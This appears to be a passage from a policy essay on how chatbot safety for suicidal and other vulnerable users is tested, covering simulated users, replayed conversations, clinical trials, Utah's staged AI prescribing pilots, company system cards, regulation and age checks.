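The simulated patients succeeded too often, and the scenarios in which they struggled to name a relevant condition were not the ones in which people struggled. When the task was to choose an action, a simulated score 10 points higher went with a human score only 2 to 3 points higher. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did. A developer who used these results to decide which problems to fix first would often choose badly.

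Simulations are more useful for finding bad replies than for estimating how often they occur. If a simulated user gets a chatbot to supply a suicide method, the failure is real even if few people would write the same messages. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, lists mental health tests with "adversarial user simulations", in which simulated users try to draw out bad replies. These users are unrepresentative by design, so their failure rate can't be used directly in the weighted average.

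Developers could make simulated users more realistic by comparing them with transcripts that real users agree to share. They could check how many messages people send before mentioning suicide, and how often people answer "I'm fine" when asked. If simulated users always tell the truth when a chatbot asks about risk, the safeguard will look better than it is.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can also give a new model conversations that people had with an older one and grade the new model's next reply, so they don't have to guess how people write. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests that represent difficult examples from real use.

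A replay of old conversations is realistic for only one reply, because everything the person wrote afterward was a response to the old model. It also can't include people the new version will attract. For example, teenagers who will start using a chatbot when it gets a voice feature have no earlier conversations to replay.

The choice of conversations can also make the new model look better than it is. Suppose an old and a new model each fail in 5% of conversations, independently of each other. On a test built only from the old model's failures, the old model scores 0% and the new one about 95%, even though they are equally good. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its tests of attempts to trick Astra into giving harmful help, where earlier models score lower partly because the prompts were designed to defeat them. Adding a random sample of conversations would give a fairer comparison.

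### Enrolling people at high risk

Written, simulated and replayed conversations can't show whether a suicidal person is better or worse off a month later. Researchers have to study suicidal people to find that out. The main objection to such studies is that a participant could die after using a chatbot the researchers supplied, and someone in crisis may not be able to weigh that risk before consenting.

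Researchers can avoid much of this problem by studying people who already use chatbots. Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed 202 people from an ordinary online panel, and 37.1% had thought of killing themselves in the past year. The survey did not expose anyone to a new chatbot, but it relied on participants' memories and had no comparison group, so it couldn't measure the chatbots' effects.

Researchers could test a chatbot in a randomized trial that includes suicidal people, as trials of other digital help have done. An Australian trial of the self-help app LifeBuoy enrolled 455 young adults who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Researchers could begin with people whose suicidal thoughts are in the past, and enroll people with current suicidal thoughts only if no serious problems appear. They could agree on a safety plan with each participant, keep a clinician on call at night and let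 an independent board stop the trial. The comparison group could get follow-up calls from trained counselors instead of a place on a waiting list.

These safeguards protect participants but also change what the trial measures. In the Therabot trial, staff stepped in over safety concerns and corrected some replies, which nobody does for a person using ChatGPT alone. Researchers can partly correct for this by publishing every intervention and counting each bad reply as a failure, even if a clinician prevented any harm. Neither step accounts for people who refuse to join because a clinician will read their conversations, and watching existing users after release may be the only way to get evidence about them.

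### Utah's staged release

In a staged release, a company starts with few users and close supervision, then expands if nothing goes wrong. Utah is using this approach for AI prescribing. In October 2026, Nolla Health announced a one-year pilot in which its AI system issues new prescriptions for topical acne treatments. The pilot is open only to adults, who verify their identity, answer medical questions and scan their faces so the app can score the severity of their acne. It accepts only mild to moderate cases and refers severe or complex ones to a doctor, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026).

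For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For patients 101 to 500, the system issues prescriptions itself and physicians review every case afterward. After that, physicians check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a weekly check, while ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports a monthly check of 10% of prescriptions, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor. Before each expansion, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

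The agreement target is fairly demanding. If physicians agreed with only 90% of the system's prescriptions in the long run, the system would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of the first 100. The safety target is much weaker. A serious harm that affects one patient in 200 has a 61% chance of not appearing among 100 patients, and an 8% chance among 500. Once physicians read only 10% of prescriptions, a bad one has a 90% chance of going unreviewed unless the patient reports a problem.

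Good early results could be misleading if later patients differ from the first ones. The first patients may have read about the pilot in the news, and they pay a discounted $4.99 a month. An earlier press release from Nolla Health advertised its acne service in more than 40 states at $59 a month. A higher price could leave mostly people with worse acne or more money, or it might change little except the number of patients, as the Swedish telehealth fee did. Later patients may also have learned from friends which answers lead to a prescription.

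Nolla could check for such changes, because its app records a severity score for everyone. The company could compare the first 100 patients with the next 400 by score, age, previous treatment and how often the app refers them to a doctor. This comparison would detect only large differences. If 20% of the first 100 patients had tried a prescription before, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way.

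An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, suggests that performance can look worse after launch. When the pilot launched in January, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that the AI agreed with doctors in more than 99% of cases, according to Doctronic's own data. During the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals it recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The two figures may measure different things, and the later one comes from a small sample that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed. If they are comparable, disagreement rose from less than 1% to 9%.

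Utah also gives companies a reason to watch later patients closely. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm from the system's outputs.

When a chatbot company stages a release, giving the new feature to a random 1% of existing accounts is better than giving it to the first people who sign up, because the random sample should resemble the company's other existing users. But the sample leaves out people who will open an account only after they hear about the feature, so the company would have to repeat its checks after the full release, when publicity has brought them in.

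### What companies measure and regulators ask for

AI companies publish the results of many tests in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks at release. In October 2025 OpenAI said its standard tests for new models would also cover emotional reliance on AI and mental health emergencies other than suicide. The emotional reliance tests check for replies that encourage unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT.

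The September 2026 card for Astra includes separate tests for users under 18, covering emotional reliance, self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. These come close to testing one vulnerable group separately, but OpenAI ran them with its protections for teenagers switched on, and ChatGPT applies those protections only to users it knows or predicts to be under 18. Suppose ChatGPT recognizes 800 of 1,000 teenagers and gives 2% of them a bad reply, but gives one to 10% of the other 200. Then 16 recognized teenagers and 20 unrecognized ones get bad replies, so the tests would cover fewer than half of the failures.

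Anthropic runs its self-harm tests without the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation, to see how the model behaves on its own. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that some replies about suicide and self-harm were worse than earlier models' replies. Anthropic says it largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its own website, claude.ai. Other companies build products on the same models and write their own system prompts, so that change doesn't necessarily protect their users.

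All these tests rate replies and don't measure what happens to the people who receive them. OpenAI's tests focus on difficult cases, so readers also can't combine the scores with a forecast of the user mix to estimate the total number of bad replies.

Regulators mostly start with what a product is for, which can leave out general-purpose chatbots. Under guidance the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, published in February 2025, a digital mental health tool's regulatory status depends on its intended purpose and how it works. A company selling a chatbot for writing emails may fall outside such rules even if a million people ask it about suicide.

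In November 2025, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee discussed mental health devices that use generative AI. It considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, and how the risks would change if people could get it without a prescription. Requiring a prescription also screens patients, so evidence from prescribed use can't be assumed to apply when the requirement is removed. The FDA had not authorized any generative AI model when Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent* discussed Doctronic's pilot. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's system raises the question of whether it too needs FDA review, since Utah can waive only its own laws.

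Utah is now drafting permanent rules. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a November 2026 draft that classifies clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides. The draft counts a clinician's review as meaningful only if the clinician checks each patient's result before the patient receives it. These definitions concern supervision. A rule aimed at changes in the mix of users would also require companies to report who uses the system and retest it when that changes.

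### Why the user mix keeps changing

A forecast of who will use a product can be right at release and wrong six months later. A price cut can bring in people who couldn't afford the service, and a news story people who had never heard of it. A memory feature may attract people who want a companion, and a voice feature may attract those who find typing hard. When a rival chatbot closes or restricts a feature, some of its users may arrive within days, even if the product they move to hasn't changed.

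Safeguards also affect who uses a chatbot. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 21.3% of high-risk users had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One was afraid that if a hospital admitted her, nobody would look after her husband, who had Alzheimer's disease. If a chatbot begins to alert relatives or emergency services, people with such fears may leave or stop mentioning suicide.

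When a safeguard drives people away, a company's own records can show an improvement that didn't happen. Suppose 1,000 suicidal people use a chatbot that gives 2% of them a dangerous reply. A new safeguard halves that rate but drives 400 of them to a rival chatbot where the rate is 4%. The company sees dangerous replies fall from 20 to 6. But another 16 people receive one from the rival, so the total rises to 22. If half of those 400 had called a friend instead, the total would be 14 and the safeguard would have helped. To find out which happened, the company has to ask a sample of the people who left what they did next.

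### Age checks and other gates

A developer can keep some people out instead of preparing for everyone who might come. Age checks, identity checks and screening questions make the people who use the chatbot more like the people in its trial. But these checks also restore some of the friction that the chatbot removed, which can turn away people in need.

Strict age checks affect adults too. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 10% of them minors, and it estimates age correctly for 95% of each group. It will identify 95,000 minors but also classify 45,000 adults as minors. If those adults have to upload an identity document, some will give up, and those who most want privacy may be the most likely to. Someone who fears being hospitalized has a good reason not to attach their name to a conversation about suicide.

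The value of an age check depends on what minors do when it stops them. It may protect them if they talk to a parent or counselor instead. But they may get replies meant for adults if they lie about their age, and they may be in more danger if they move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Most of the young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody, so developers can't assume that an adult will take over.

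Screening questions work best when someone is ready to help the people they screen out. Another Utah pilot, run by Legion Health, renews some psychiatric prescriptions for stable patients who have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year. Any sign of suicidal thoughts or mania leads to an immediate handoff to a human clinician, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. The handoff is much easier to arrange because these patients already have a psychiatrist, whereas a general-purpose chatbot can usually offer only a phone number.

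A developer can also give people access but change what the chatbot does for them. OpenAI's rules for teenagers, for example, forbid romantic role-play but allow ordinary conversation and encourage them to contact a trusted adult. The developer then has to test how the chatbot responds to teenagers, including those whose age is misjudged.
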